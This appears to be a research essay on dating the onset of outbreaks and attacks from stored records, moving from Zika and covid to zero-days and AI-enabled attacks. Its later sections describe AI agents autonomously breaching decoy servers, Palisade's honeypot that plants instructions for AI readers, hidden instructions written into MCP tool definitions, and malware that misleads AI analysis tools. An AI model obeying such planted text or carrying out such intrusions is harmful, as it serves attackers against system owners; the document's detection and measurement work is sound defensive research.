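Costa Rica was better prepared because it had monitored microcephaly through a national registry since 1985. *Zika Virus–Associated Birth Defects, Costa Rica, 2016–2018* (Benavides-Lara, Barboza-Arguello and colleagues, 2021) reports that the rate rose from 4.2 per 10,000 births in 2011–2015 to 15.5 during the outbreak, a 3.7-fold increase with a narrow interval of 3.0 to 4.5.

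But Costa Rica's baseline didn't show how much of the increase Zika had caused, which required following up individual babies. At the old rate, the 143,930 births during the outbreak would have produced about 60 cases of microcephaly, and the registry counted more than 220. Doctors classified only 20 of these as confirmed or probable Zika cases, though the true share may be higher because tests for the virus in newborns are unreliable. In 99 others, the head reached a normal size within a year and doctors found nothing else wrong. Benavides-Lara and colleagues accept that heightened awareness probably contributed to the rise. Morris, Limb and colleagues, in *Prevalence of microcephaly*, similarly found that doctors in Latin American registries outside Brazil had attributed only 29 of 687 cases to Zika.

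### Estimating a start date from the first few cases

The pattern of early cases can give some idea of when an outbreak began, even if nobody was watching at the time. Conservation biologists use optimal linear estimation to estimate when a species died out, since the last animal seen was probably not the last one alive. In *Dating first cases of COVID-19*, Roberts, Rossman and Jarić (2021) ran the method backwards in time to estimate when the first cases occurred.

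The analyst lists the days with at least one case and keeps the earliest k of them, usually between 5 and 10. Several cases on one day count once, because they may be connected. Let D be the number of days from the first of these case days to the last, and let d₂, d₃ and so on be the number of days from the first to each one in between. The spacing gives a shape parameter:

v = [ln(D/d₂) + ln(D/d₃) + … + ln(D/d₍k−1₎)] / (k − 1)

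A low v means that cases thin out towards the beginning, which leaves more room for earlier ones that nobody saw. The earliest records of many different processes follow approximately the same family of distributions, so the analyst doesn't have to know how the disease spreads. The estimated start is a weighted sum of the k dates, with weights that depend on v and k. The latest date gets a negative weight, which pushes the estimate back beyond the first case. The 95 percent limit on how early the start could be lies

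D × c/(1 − c) days before the first case, where c = (k/3.00)^(−v)

The 3.00 is the same −ln 0.05 that gives the rule of three.

Suppose the first trace of the invented Heron agent was on 2 May, followed by others on 8, 12, 15 and 17 May. Then D is 15 and v is about 0.37. The estimated start is 20 April, 12 days before the first trace, and the limit is 18 February. The interval contains the true start date, 11 April. But the limit is earlier than Heron's release on 1 March, so the calculation adds no information beyond the release date.

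For covid-19 in China, Roberts and colleagues estimated a first case on 17 November 2019, with an early limit of 4 October. Their results for Europe show how fragile such estimates can be. They first removed unusually early cases that had probably not led to wider spread, including one in Italy on 31 January 2020. Including that case moved the estimate for Italy from 20 February to 1 January and the early limit back to August 2019. For France, the early limit was 4 January 2020, but a later review of hospital records found a patient who had come to an emergency ward on 27 December 2019.

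The Chinese estimate also relied on case data that others later corrected. Jijón, Czuppon and colleagues (2024), in *Using early detection data to estimate the date of emergence*, reran the calculation on newer data and found that both the date and the interval changed substantially. They proposed instead simulating how an outbreak grows and how doctors find it.

Each simulation starts with one infected person. Each infected person infects 2.5 others on average, but a few infect many and most infect none. The model draws a random delay before each new infection, averaging about five and a half days. It then gives each infection a 15 percent chance of detection, after a further random delay. The simulation stops on the day it reaches 3,072 detected cases, the number with symptoms in Wuhan by 19 January 2020. The researchers keep it only if the first infection comes before the first observed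 case and the growth in cases roughly matches the real curve. They then line up the last day of the simulation with 19 January and count back to find the date of the first infection. They run simulations until they have kept 5,000, about 14 percent of all runs.

The median date of the first infection was 28 November 2019, 52 days before the simulations ended. In 95 percent of simulations it fell between 2 November and 9 December, and the earliest was on 26 September. The outbreak typically went undetected for about nine days. In tests on invented outbreaks with known start dates, the method's median estimate was within two or three days of the true date. The Wuhan date was also close to earlier estimates based on genetic differences between virus samples, which are largely independent evidence.

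This model depends less than optimal linear estimation on any one early case. With an outdated dataset that put the first case on 2 December instead of 10 December, its estimated start was only about a week earlier. But it requires far more prior knowledge, including how fast the disease spreads and what share of infections doctors detect. A higher detection rate gives a later start date, because the outbreak needs less time to produce the same number of known cases. Jijón and colleagues also assume that these quantities stay constant and that every case descends from one first infection. They say the method would not suit the arrival of covid-19 in France, where many travellers brought the virus in separately.

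### Testing stored samples

Stored samples can provide direct evidence of earlier cases. Italian researchers tested 40 wastewater samples from northern Italy and found the covid-19 virus in some from 18 December 2019, more than six weeks before the country's first confirmed case. Roberts and colleagues note that this finding is hard to reconcile with their estimate of 20 February but fits the estimate that includes the early case.

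Contamination can produce such findings. The usual test copies genetic material until there is enough to detect, so a trace of virus carried over from a recent sample on laboratory equipment can make an old sample test positive. The danger is greatest for the earliest positive result, which is also the one that would change the start date. Jijón and colleagues argue that claims of widespread circulation outside China before January 2020 need extraordinary evidence, with controls to exclude false positives. One control is to mix in samples from several years earlier without telling the laboratory staff which they are, because a positive result from those would show that the laboratory or the test is at fault.

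Old blood can also reveal another kind of false positive. Some Zika tests look for antibodies, the proteins that the immune system makes after an infection, and antibodies to the related dengue virus can trigger a positive result. *Modulated Zika virus NS1 conjugate offers advantages for accurate detection* evaluated a new test on 147 blood samples taken in Brazil before Zika's recognised arrival. Of these, 29 came from blood donors in 2013, and 23 of those contained dengue antibodies. As with the emails from 2015, any positive result from the 2013 samples should be a mistake. The other 118 samples came from clinic patients in 2014. If Zika had been circulating for as long as 22 months by December 2015, it was already in Brazil for most of 2014, so a positive result from that year could be a false positive or an early case.

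### From diseases to attackers

Much of this practice would work for AI-enabled attacks. Before a new model comes out, analysts can write down which attacks they will count and how they will recognise them. They can use the same data source before and after the release, and they can add negative controls. If a company's staff report more AI-enabled break-ins after a model's release, but also more lost laptops, they may simply be reporting more of everything. But the control must be something attackers cannot switch away from. Ordinary password theft would be a poor choice because it might fall as criminals move to AI agents, which would make the rise in AI-enabled attacks look more convincing than it should.

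Vaccine researchers also have the advantage of medical records that show who received the vaccine. The victim of a break-in usually can't tell whether the attacker used AI, so analysts often have to compare all attacks before a release with all attacks after it, and any other changes over that period also affect the result.

Start-date models transfer less well to AI-enabled attacks. An epidemic can grow from one person, but a model's release gives thousands of people the means to attack independently on the same day. Attacks also have no equivalent of an incubation period, since one gang may attack within hours and another may prepare for months. Most importantly, Jijón and colleagues could use a published estimate of the share of infections that doctors detect, but the share of AI-agent attacks that are detected is unknown and probably changes over time. Optimal linear estimation doesn't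 require this share, but it relies on the spacing of the cases that people noticed. If the first groups to use AI agents were also the most careful, the method would estimate when careless attackers began.

Published definitions are also a problem for detecting attacks because, as Axelsson warned, attackers change their methods once they know a signature. Brazil's health ministry did not face this problem when it announced its 32-centimetre limit for babies' head size.

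Stored data partly avoid this problem. An attacker who broke into a network in April could not have avoided a signature that nobody developed until September. They may have deleted logs on the machines they controlled but could not alter copies that somebody else had already stored.

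## Searching old malware and network records for attacks discovered later

A retrospective search checks old records for a signature that analysts worked out later. Symantec's antivirus software reported which programs customers downloaded, including ones that looked harmless, and the company's analysts later learned that some of these programs were malicious. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, used the reports to find zero-day attacks that nobody had noticed at the time.

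### From a known flaw back to the first download

Bilge and Dumitras worked backwards from flaws that were already public:

1. They listed disclosed flaws in Windows and Windows software, with the date of each disclosure. Symantec's public descriptions of malware told them which malicious programs exploited each flaw.
2. They collected every file that Symantec's antivirus software had detected under those programs' names. The software identifies a file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that works like a fingerprint.
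3. They looked for those hashes in the download reports, which covered about 300 million files on 11 million computers between February 2008 and March 2012. The earliest download gave the estimated start of the attack.
4. They compared that date with the disclosure date. If the download came first, they counted the attack as a zero-day.

The download reports covered only programs, so the researchers added an optional step to detect exploits hidden in documents. They looked for programs that a malicious document installs when opened. This confirmed two of the attacks but found no new ones.

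For example, the flaw in Windows shortcut files that the Stuxnet worm exploited became public on 17 July 2010. The download reports showed that a customer had downloaded a file linked to the flaw on 13 February 2008, 29 months earlier.

The search found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, and 11 of them were not previously known as zero-days. The attacks lasted from 19 days to 30 months before disclosure, averaging 312 days. For 15 of the 18 flaws, the attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. For eight, they reached three or fewer, so a search of one million computers would probably have missed most of those eight.

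Public databases gave an exploit release date in only four of the 18 cases, and all four dates were within a day of disclosure. Attackers had been using these exploits for at least eight months by then. After disclosure the number of attacks grew, in some cases as much as 100,000-fold, so an observer without the old records would have noticed the later attacks and missed the earliest ones.

Bilge and Dumitras describe their durations as lower bounds, because the download reports go back only to February 2008. The two earliest start dates they found were 5 and 13 February 2008, so those attacks may well have begun before the records did, which is another case of left-censoring. The 11 million computers were also only a sample, and an attack's first victim may not have been a Symantec customer.

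The method could overstate these durations, however, because it links files to flaws through Symantec's names for malware, and some names cover many versions. Symantec linked the shortcut flaw to four names and 3,597 files. If an early version of a worm spread in some other way and the worm acquired the exploit later, its first download would give too early a date for the flaw's first use. There is other evidence that the shortcut flaw was used more than two years before disclosure, but the same doubt applies to the flaw with the 5 February date, which Symantec linked to five names.

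The search also missed most of the zero-days that analysts already knew about. Symantec's analysts published yearly lists of zero-days, and the search found about two of these a year and missed about eight, a sensitivity of around 20 percent. Some of the missed attacks worked through websites and left no file for the antivirus software to detect, and some used documents. Others hit so few organisations that no computer in the sample received the file. Many were polymorphic, which means that the malware changes its code from copy to copy. Each copy then has a different hash, so the hash of a copy that the antivirus software caught in 2010 will not match the hash of a copy that somebody downloaded in 2008.

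Comparing two incomplete lists of attacks can give a rough estimate of how many are on neither, a method ecologists call capture-recapture. The search found about five zero-days a year and the analysts found about ten, with two on both lists. The search therefore caught a fifth of the analysts' zero-days. If it also caught a fifth of all zero-days, the total would be about 25 a year. The two lists together contain 13, which leaves about 12 on neither. This estimate assumes that being on one list did not make an attack more likely to be on the other. But both lists would tend to miss an attack on only three computers, so the true number is probably higher.

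### Heartbleed and the value of finding nothing

A search that finds nothing is also informative if researchers can say exactly where and when they looked. The best example concerns Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the software that many websites used to encrypt their connections. OpenSSL lets one computer send another a short "heartbeat" message, state its length and ask for it back. The faulty versions did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send almost nothing, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive nearly that much of the server's memory, possibly including passwords and encryption keys.

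A server attacked in this way is unlikely to hold any evidence of it, as Dark Reading's *Debugging The Myths Of Heartbleed* points out. Only a network that had stored its raw traffic could look back. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, found four such stores:

| Source | Size | Traffic stored before the disclosure on 7 April 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | about 137,000 addresses | February–March 2012, February–March 2013, and from 23 January 2014 |
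| NERSC, a US supercomputing centre | about 65,500 addresses | from February 2014 |
| International Computer Science Institute | 512 addresses | from the start of April 2014 |
| A honeypot on Amazon's cloud | one honeypot | from November 2013 |

The researchers found no attempt to exploit the flaw in any of this traffic up to 7 April. The first attempt came 21 hours and 29 minutes after the disclosure, when a computer at the University of Latvia targeted 13 machines at the Berkeley laboratory. By the end of April they had counted 5,948 attempts from 692 sources.

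The later attempts show that the detector worked, which makes the earlier zero far more convincing. But they are a poor count of attacks, because two public services that check whether a server is vulnerable made 3,980 of them, about two-thirds, and some of the rest came from the researchers' own scans. The researchers treated a heartbeat sent before any ordinary data as one sign of an attack. They guarded against false positives by checking older traffic by hand to confirm that legitimate software never does this.

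The records cover less than a third of the time in which attackers could have exploited the bug. The faulty version of OpenSSL came out on 14 March 2012, 754 days before the disclosure. The Berkeley traffic covers about 150 of those days, and adding the honeypot raises the total to at most 235. For much of that time, the honeypot was the only source. Nobody had stored any traffic from April 2012 to January 2013, or from April to October 2013.

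Durumeric and colleagues conclude that nobody who knew of the flaw scanned widely for it during the periods covered. That seems right, but Threatpost noted that this does not rule out attacks on specific servers. The sample was also smaller than the number of addresses suggests, because the Berkeley laboratory blocks scanners aggressively, and even after the disclosure attackers reached only 217 machines across three of the four sources.

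Two other organisations said they had found earlier attacks. TeskaLabs, a software company, reported that one of its SeaCat servers had recorded an attack before the disclosure of Heartbleed. The digital rights group EFF pointed out that an ordinary scanning tool could leave the same pattern and that one of the addresses in the log belonged to the tool's maker. TeskaLabs withdrew its conclusions in *SeaCat and OpenSSL Heartbleed Bug* (2014), saying it had no hard evidence either way.

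The other report is harder to dismiss. Terrence Koeman had kept traffic logs from November 2013 on magnetic tape, and in them he found a three-byte heartbeat message whose length field was set to 16,384 bytes. Legitimate software has no reason to send such a message. EFF reported that the senders' addresses seemed to belong to a network of machines that was recording conversations in public chat rooms. It thought this activity made more sense for an intelligence agency than for ordinary criminals.

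Koeman's log does not contradict the larger study, because only one of the study's four sources, the honeypot, was recording in November 2013. But it is a single log, and EFF asked other network operators to look for the same pattern before anyone drew a firm conclusion. The bytes he found were also identical to those in the exploit that circulated publicly in April 2014. That could be a coincidence, since 16,384 bytes is the largest block the encryption protocol normally allows and therefore an obvious choice. The bytes would also match if later traffic had got into the log. The evidence therefore shows that attacks began no later than 8 April 2014, with one unconfirmed trace five months earlier.

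### Rereading two years of traffic with later signatures

Both studies relied on data that companies and laboratories had kept for other purposes. In *The CVE Wayback Machine*, Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) used DScope, a system they had built to record traffic for later study. It rents about 300 machines at a time on Amazon's cloud and replaces each one after about ten minutes with another at a new address. The machines accept every connection but send nothing back, so they record only the first thing a visitor sends. Between March 2021 and March 2023, DScope collected 3 terabytes of traffic at 5 million addresses.

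The researchers then ran attack signatures from the network company Cisco over the whole collection, including traffic that had arrived before Cisco wrote the signatures. They used only signatures for flaws that became public during those two years. When a signature matched traffic older than itself, they reviewed that traffic by hand. Most of these early matches were mistakes. Some signatures, for example, matched any visit to a particular web address, including visits by people guessing passwords. The researchers dropped flaws whose signatures were this imprecise, which left 63 flaws and about 146,000 attempts to exploit them.

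For 57 of the 63 flaws, the first attempt came after publication, often soon after. Attackers tried the other six, about 10 percent, before publication. The first attempt came more than 200 days early for five of them and about a day early for the sixth. Four of these six first attempts date from March 2021, when recording began, so attacks on those four may have started even earlier. Only about 1 percent of all attempts came before publication, so someone who sampled a few hundred could easily have concluded that early exploitation hardly ever happens.

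The stored traffic also gave earlier dates than official records. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, which includes 44 of the 63. DScope recorded attempts on 26 of these before CISA listed them, and for half of the 44 it did so more than 30 days before. But CISA only started the catalogue in November 2021, months after attackers had begun using some of the flaws that spring, so it could not have listed those any sooner.

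In one of the six early cases, the date of the first attack depends on what counts as an attack. A serious flaw in Confluence, a program that companies use for internal documents, became public in June 2022, but DScope had recorded matching traffic 444 days earlier. Pauley and colleagues found that this traffic would have let the sender take over a vulnerable Confluence server. They also found that the senders were trying a general technique that works on various programs sharing a component, including Confluence, rather than targeting Confluence itself. The attempts were real, but the senders may have known nothing about the flaw. Whether March 2021 counts as the onset depends on whether the attack channel includes any attempt that would have worked or only deliberate use of the flaw.

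### How well the method suits AI use

All three studies relied on raw data that had been kept before anyone knew what to look for. Symantec's download reports covered even files that seemed harmless at the time, so it could date attacks to before its software could detect the malware. It could not have done this if it had stored only virus detections.

Comparable data on AI use is patchy. Large collections of malware exist, notably VirusTotal, where people upload suspicious files for dozens of antivirus programs to check. But a break-in by an AI agent may leave no file. The agent sends commands that a person could have typed, and the clearest evidence of AI use, the prompts and the model's replies, stays with the attacker and whoever runs the model. If an infected computer contacts a commercial model, the connection is encrypted, and stored traffic would look much like that of an employee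 using a chatbot.

Another problem is that VirusTotal holds only what people choose to upload, so an analyst who finds no AI malware there from 2022 cannot say what share of that year's malware the search covered. Durumeric and colleagues, by contrast, could state which addresses they had watched on which days.

A precise signature is even harder to find, because AI use rarely leaves anything as definite as the contradiction within a single message that identifies Heartbleed. Hashes are little help against malware that has a model write new code each time it runs, because every victim may receive different code, as with the polymorphic malware that Bilge and Dumitras missed. Decoys that test whether a visitor is an AI agent can create a sharper signature, but only from the day somebody sets them up. As in the Confluence case, a match may also identify the attack correctly without showing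 what was behind it, since a server log can contain an agent's exact commands without showing that an agent sent them.

### Dating malware that calls a model

Malware that queries a language model while it runs is easier to find. To use a commercial model, a program needs a prompt and an API key, a password that identifies the paying customer. Malware authors have usually written both into the program. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, in *LABScon25 Replay*, describe how SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, looked for these prompts and keys in a year-long retrospective search of VirusTotal. OpenAI's keys, for example, contain a recognisable piece of encoded text.

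The search found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Most were harmless programs whose developers had left a key in them, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. A key is reliable evidence that a program can call a model, but it is almost no evidence of what the program is for. The researchers therefore also searched for prompts and used a language model to pick out those that looked malicious.

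This led them to MalTerminal, a Windows program that asks OpenAI's GPT-4 to write either ransomware or code that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Its age can be estimated without an upload date. eSecurity Planet's *MalTerminal Malware Turns GPT-4 Into a Ransomware Factory* explains that the program contacts OpenAI through an interface the company has since phased out, which suggests that it was written before November 2023. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and only early testers could have written a working program that called it before then. That leaves a window of about eight months. The November limit is less certain, because an author could have copied outdated sample code in 2024.

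MalTerminal is the earliest known malware of this kind, but it does not establish when attacks began. eSecurity Planet treats it as a sign that attackers were already experimenting in the real world. The evidence supports the more cautious reading in The Hacker News (2025), which reports no sign that anyone ever used it in an attack and notes that it may be a demonstration or a tool for authorised security testing.

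In August 2025, the security company ESET found PromptLock, ransomware that uses a model to write the scripts that search a victim's files, steal them and encrypt them. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) identifies it as Ransomware 3.0, an academic research prototype. It would therefore have been a mistake to date the first AI-run ransomware attack from PromptLock's discovery.

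The evidence of real use is better for LAMEHUG, also called PROMPTSTEAL, which uses an AI model to generate commands while it runs. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro attribute it to APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. Other malware tries to manipulate AI systems. Check Point Research describes a sample containing text meant to mislead AI tools that analyse malware. Somebody in the Netherlands uploaded the sample to VirusTotal in early June 2025.

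The earliest dates for these programs, and for one that a model may have helped to write, refer to different events:

| Malware | Role of AI | Earliest date | What the date refers to | Used in real attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalTerminal | Writes code while the malware runs | March–November 2023 | Estimated time of writing | No evidence |
| FunkSec | Probably helped to write the malware | 1–6 January 2025 | Building of the program files | Yes |
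| Check Point's sample | Target of the attack | Early June 2025 | Upload to VirusTotal | Unclear |
| PromptLock | Writes code while the malware runs | August 2025 | Discovery | No, a research prototype |
| LAMEHUG | Writes commands while the malware runs | By September 2025 | Press coverage | Yes |

Attackers can also avoid these signatures. PromptLock used a model that runs locally, so a search for commercial API keys would miss it. Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload* describes a version of LAMEHUG that encodes its prompt, which would hide it from a plain-text search. Searches can also produce false positives. Akamai, an internet security company, found malware that disguises messages to its controller as calls to a language model, and anyone searching network logs for such calls would wrongly count it as using AI.

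### Dating malware that a model wrote

If a model only helped to write the malware, the program contains no key or prompt. Analysts then have to judge from the style of the code whether a model was used, and a baseline shows how unreliable that can be. *MASCOT-Android* (Li and colleagues, 2026) collected the source code of 1,093 malicious Android programs from GitHub, with development dates from January 2011 to January 2025. The researchers ran AI-code detectors on the collection and concluded that language models are already contributing to malware to some extent.

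But the share of programs that the detectors labelled as AI-assisted starts to rise in 2017 and 2018, years before developers had models that could write such programs. Unless the dates are wrong, those labels are false positives. Because they were already increasing, subtracting the old rate from the new one is not enough to correct for them. Human coding habits may have been gradually changing in ways that the detectors mistake for AI, and that change could have continued after 2022 without AI. The conclusion may still be true, but a rise in these labels is weak evidence for it.

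The speed of development is another possible clue. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the ransomware program FunkSec in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). Several groups of researchers believe an AI model helped to write FunkSec. Unit 42 found seven versions that the developer had built between 1 and 6 January 2025, and suggests that this pace points to AI assistance. The report includes no figure for how often ransomware developers produced new versions before they had AI, so it is hard to tell whether seven in six days is unusual.

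Unit 42 also ran a search similar to Bilge and Dumitras's. It gathered 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and looked for their hashes in records from customers' computers. Only 12 appeared in those records, and seven of these were versions of FunkSec. Unit 42 concludes that most AI malware is demonstration or test code that never reaches a real victim.

That may be right, but the search could not have found much else. The report appeared in August 2026, but the records from customers' computers run only from December 2024 to June 2025, so they can't include any sample written later. The search also looked for exact files, so it would miss any version that researchers had not collected. An author who builds a new version every day could infect many computers using only such versions. Some of the 12 also have only a loose connection to AI. Unit 42 included one because it arrived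 alongside lures that used AI branding. Palo Alto Networks could resolve some of these problems by extending the search past June 2025 and publishing the date on which each file first appeared.

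## Honeypots as counters of AI attackers

Unit 42 had to look for AI malware among ordinary customers' records. A honeypot, by contrast, receives so little harmless traffic that even one or two detections can be informative.

Honeypots also receive some innocent traffic. Researchers and search engines for internet-connected devices probe them, and after the Heartbleed disclosure, two public testing services made about two-thirds of the recorded attempts to exploit the bug. AI has added more innocent visitors, such as crawlers that collect web pages for AI companies and assistants that browse for their users. These may well visit a decoy website, but they have no reason to guess the password of a login server. A decoy login server is therefore a better place to count hacking agents than a decoy website.

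Honeypots miss attackers who choose specific targets. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Amazon* that hackers linked to China used autonomous AI agents to find and exploit a zero-day in MONAI Label, a medical imaging program. A honeypot could have recorded that attack only if it had imitated MONAI Label and the hackers had tried it. Honeypots also miss attackers who recognise them and leave. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, acknowledges that attackers know about its honeypots and often change their techniques. Honeypot counts therefore cover attackers who scan widely and don't examine their targets closely.

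### Palisade's decoy login server

In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) describe a decoy they built at Palisade Research, which studies AI risks. They started with Cowrie, a free program that imitates a server controlled remotely by typed commands. They ran it at ten internet addresses in several countries, gave some of the decoys names that suggested government defence work, and listed them on search engines that hackers use.

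The honeypot uses two tests to tell AI agents from other visitors. The first is text planted in the welcome message, the output of common commands and some of the files. It instructs any language model that reads it to do something odd, such as typing a command that exists on no real server. A follow-up requires some general knowledge, such as the name of the first US president. An ordinary bot works through a fixed list of commands and ignores these instructions.

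A curious person could also follow the planted instructions, so the second test measures how quickly the visitor responds. The researchers had tried the decoy on agents they built with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which usually answered within about 1.5 seconds. A person needs longer to read the text, think of the answer and type it.

Neither test alone can identify an AI agent. About 96 percent of all interactions with the decoy took place within 1.5 seconds because simple bots are fast too, so the speed test only rules out people. The planted text rules out scripts, but a person can also pass that test. Palisade calls a visitor a potential agent if it passes the text test and a confirmed agent if it passes both.

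The decoy is designed to detect only agents that act by themselves. Reworr and Volkov point out that it would not detect a person who used AI to find software flaws faster and then broke in by ordinary means.

### Why the rate appears to fall

The first version of the paper, dated 10 October 2024, reported 6 potential agents in 813,202 interactions over a few weeks, or 7.4 per million. A second version, in January 2025, reported 8 in 8,130,731, or 0.98 per million. By December 2025 the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 14 in 16,629,593, or 0.84 per million. Potential agents therefore seem to have become almost nine times rarer while models were getting better at hacking.

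These are running totals, and the change is clearer when each period is counted separately. The figures below assume that Palisade did not later reclassify any early cases.

| Period | Interactions | Potential agents | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch to October 2024 | 813,202 | 6 | 7.4 |
| October 2024 to January 2025 | 7,317,529 | 2 | 0.27 |
| January to December 2025 | 8,498,862 | 6 | 0.71 |

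If the detections were independent, the early cluster is hard to explain by chance. The first period contains a tenth of the interactions recorded by January 2025. If potential agents had arrived at a steady rate per interaction, the probability of at least six of the first eight falling in that period would be about 1 in 43,000.

But the visits were probably not independent. The 14 potential agents on the dashboard came from only seven addresses, two of which are close neighbours and may belong to one operator. If two operators made the first six visits and two others made the next two, at least two of the four operators would turn up in the first tenth of the record by chance about 1 time in 19, which is unusual but not astonishing.

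Some of the visitors counted may also have been people. When the total stood at seven, only one had also passed the timing test, so at least five of the first six had failed it. One of those that failed often took more than ten seconds between commands. A new, openly advertised trap for AI agents might well attract some curious humans in its first weeks, although there is no direct evidence of this.

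The denominator is a third problem, because Palisade counts every attempt to engage with the decoy, and most attempts come from bots that try repeatedly. The busiest address on the dashboard made 156,368 attempts. The ten busiest made about 808,000, roughly as many as the whole first count. If a few such bots arrive, the rate of AI agents falls even though the number of agents hasn't changed.

Something like this seems to have happened in the second period, when the decoy recorded about 2.4 million interactions a month, compared with fewer than 800,000 a month in 2025. Palisade may have added decoys over that winter, or bots may have been unusually busy. Potential agents appeared at about the same monthly rate in both periods, roughly one every seven weeks, and only the first few weeks stand out.

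The fall probably reflects a handful of early visitors and an inflated denominator, so it is poor evidence that attackers lost interest in agents. A better denominator would be the number of decoys multiplied by the days each ran, because bots cannot inflate it.

The count of confirmed agents is more reliable than the count of potential agents, but there are only three. Each confirmed agent appeared once, from a different address, whereas three addresses in India and Thailand account for ten of the 14 potential agents, and none of those ten passed the timing test. Three confirmed agents in 16.6 million interactions is a rate of 0.18 per million, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.04 to 0.53. That interval is so wide that a tenfold change in the rate could go undetected.

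### Which models the count precedes

GPT-4 had been available for about a year and a half, and GPT-4o for several months, when Palisade's decoy went online. Developers had been connecting such models to tools since 2023. Attackers may therefore have used agents built on these models before the decoy could record them, so its first detections are left-censored and cannot show when that use began.

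The honeypot count is a baseline for later systems. The count to January 2025 predates Claude Code, the coding agent that Anthropic released in February 2025 and the espionage group misused that September. The count to December 2025 predates every model released in 2026. For these systems, the baseline rate is low but not zero, and it covers only one kind of attack, in which agents scan for poorly protected login servers and break into them.

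Nobody can extend this baseline back in time. Cowrie has existed since 2014, and many people have kept logs from it, but those decoys contained no planted text for visitors to respond to. For the same reason, researchers cannot check for false positives in the usual way, by running the detector on old data. To learn how often people pass Palisade's text test, researchers would have to recruit people to attack the decoy.

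### Amazon's much larger network

AWS's decoy network, MadPot, has tens of thousands of sensors and records nearly 2 billion interactions a day. *AWS warns internet-exposed AI systems are top target* (Sugue, 2026) describes findings Amazon published on 3 December 2026. In one case, analysts disguised a decoy as a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. MCP is a standard way for AI agents to connect to outside tools and data. The decoy offered fake tools that appeared to fetch cloud passwords and run commands.

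A visitor requested the list of tools and, within 348 milliseconds of reading their descriptions, used the right one to steal decoy credentials. It tested the credentials within ten seconds and soon opened a second connection. Over the next 12.7 minutes it took 94 actions without a syntax error. It arranged to keep its access, mapped storage and user accounts, and tried five ways of moving fake data out, switching when one failed. Amazon judged with "moderate confidence" that the visitor was an autonomous AI agent.

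The timing of the actions is strong evidence against a human attacker. Antipov (2026), in *Профессия хакера тоже под угрозой автоматизации*, reports that about a quarter of them came less than half a second apart. A script is harder to rule out. According to Antipov, Amazon argues that a script could have been as fast but could not have used previously unseen tools. That seems too strong, because MCP servers describe their tools in a machine-readable format, and a script could pick out any tool whose description mentions credentials.

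Attackers can also test stolen credentials within ten seconds without using an AI agent. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a thief who took 17 sets of decoy credentials on 29 August. Within ten seconds, someone tried to use them on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. This operator used a single script that repeated the same routine from six addresses over six days.

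The way Amazon's visitor responded to failure is better evidence. Its longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when it changed tactics, as one would expect if a model was generating the next step. Planted text like Palisade's could have provided a separate test. Amazon's "moderate confidence" seems about right.

This was the first such case that Amazon described in detail, but its sensors may have recorded earlier ones. MadPot has been running since 2010, and in Vumetric's *AWS stirs the MadPot* (2023) an Amazon security executive says that the company keeps "a huge security data lake of all the past interactions". Nobody could have attacked an MCP server before Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024, but an agent could have attacked MadPot's other decoys before then.

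Amazon, unlike Palisade, could therefore search sessions from 2021, before anyone had a capable agent. Its analysts could define the pattern precisely as rapid actions, longer pauses after failures and a new method after each pause. Every match from 2021 would be a false positive. If there were few, the analysts could work forward through 2023 and 2024 to find the first trace of an agent. The pattern is much less distinctive than an answer to planted text, so the search's value would depend largely on the number of false positives from 2021.

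### Decoys that imitate AI services

Some decoys now imitate AI systems. One MadPot decoy posed as a server running a language model, and an attacker used it to direct a team of agents. Their tasks included guessing passwords, looking for open network ports and thinking up cryptocurrency frauds. The attacker also set up a chat channel where the agents could share results.

The prompts an attacker sends to a decoy model server are much stronger evidence of AI use than timing. But these decoys catch only attackers who use models on other people's exposed servers, not those who pay for a model or run their own.

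In another case, a visitor wrote fake tool definitions to a decoy MCP server, with hidden instructions for any agent that read them. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) dates this to August. Amazon thought the visitor was testing the method, since no agent read the instructions and the visitor deleted the files afterwards. The incident is an early sign of preparation for an attack, so analysts should exclude it when dating the onset of real attacks.

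The security company Sekoia ran a decoy of Flowise, a program for building AI agents, and recorded an attacker who stole the decoy's credentials and tried to misuse its agent. The attacker may have been a person using ordinary tools. AI carries out only some of the attacks that decoys of AI services record.

The names visitors give themselves are not a reliable way to count AI attackers. The thief's script in hrbrmstr's record changed its name from one request to the next, using between 43 and 473 false names in each run. Many were the names of real AI crawlers, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity, so anyone counting AI visitors by name would have mistaken this one script for crawlers from several companies.

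In a 2026 report, the security company Darktrace described malware it had caught and believes an AI wrote. That judgement depends on the style of the code, and the detectors in the MASCOT-Android study found "AI" style even in malware from 2017. Darktrace, or anyone else with old captured files, could test the same judgement on malware from before 2022 and publish how often it is wrong.

According to the FBI's notice on ARTEX, criminals were using the tool by August 2026, but the notice is a warning and gives no count from a fixed set of sensors. Because ARTEX is open-source, researchers could run it against their own decoys, record its traffic pattern and search stored traffic for matches.

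Few of these records come with an earlier figure:

| Record | Latest finding | Earlier figure from the same sensors |
|---|---|---|
| MadPot: attempts on AI software | 6.2 million in the third quarter of 2026 | 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 |
| MadPot: median wait for an AI-targeted exploit | 107 minutes in 2026 | 19.5 hours in 2024 |
| MadPot: agent on the decoy MCP server | One case | None known, though old interactions are in storage |
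| hrbrmstr's decoys | 53 stolen credentials in six days | None, because the set-up was new |
| Sekoia's decoy | One attacker | None known |
| Darktrace's malware | One finding | None known |
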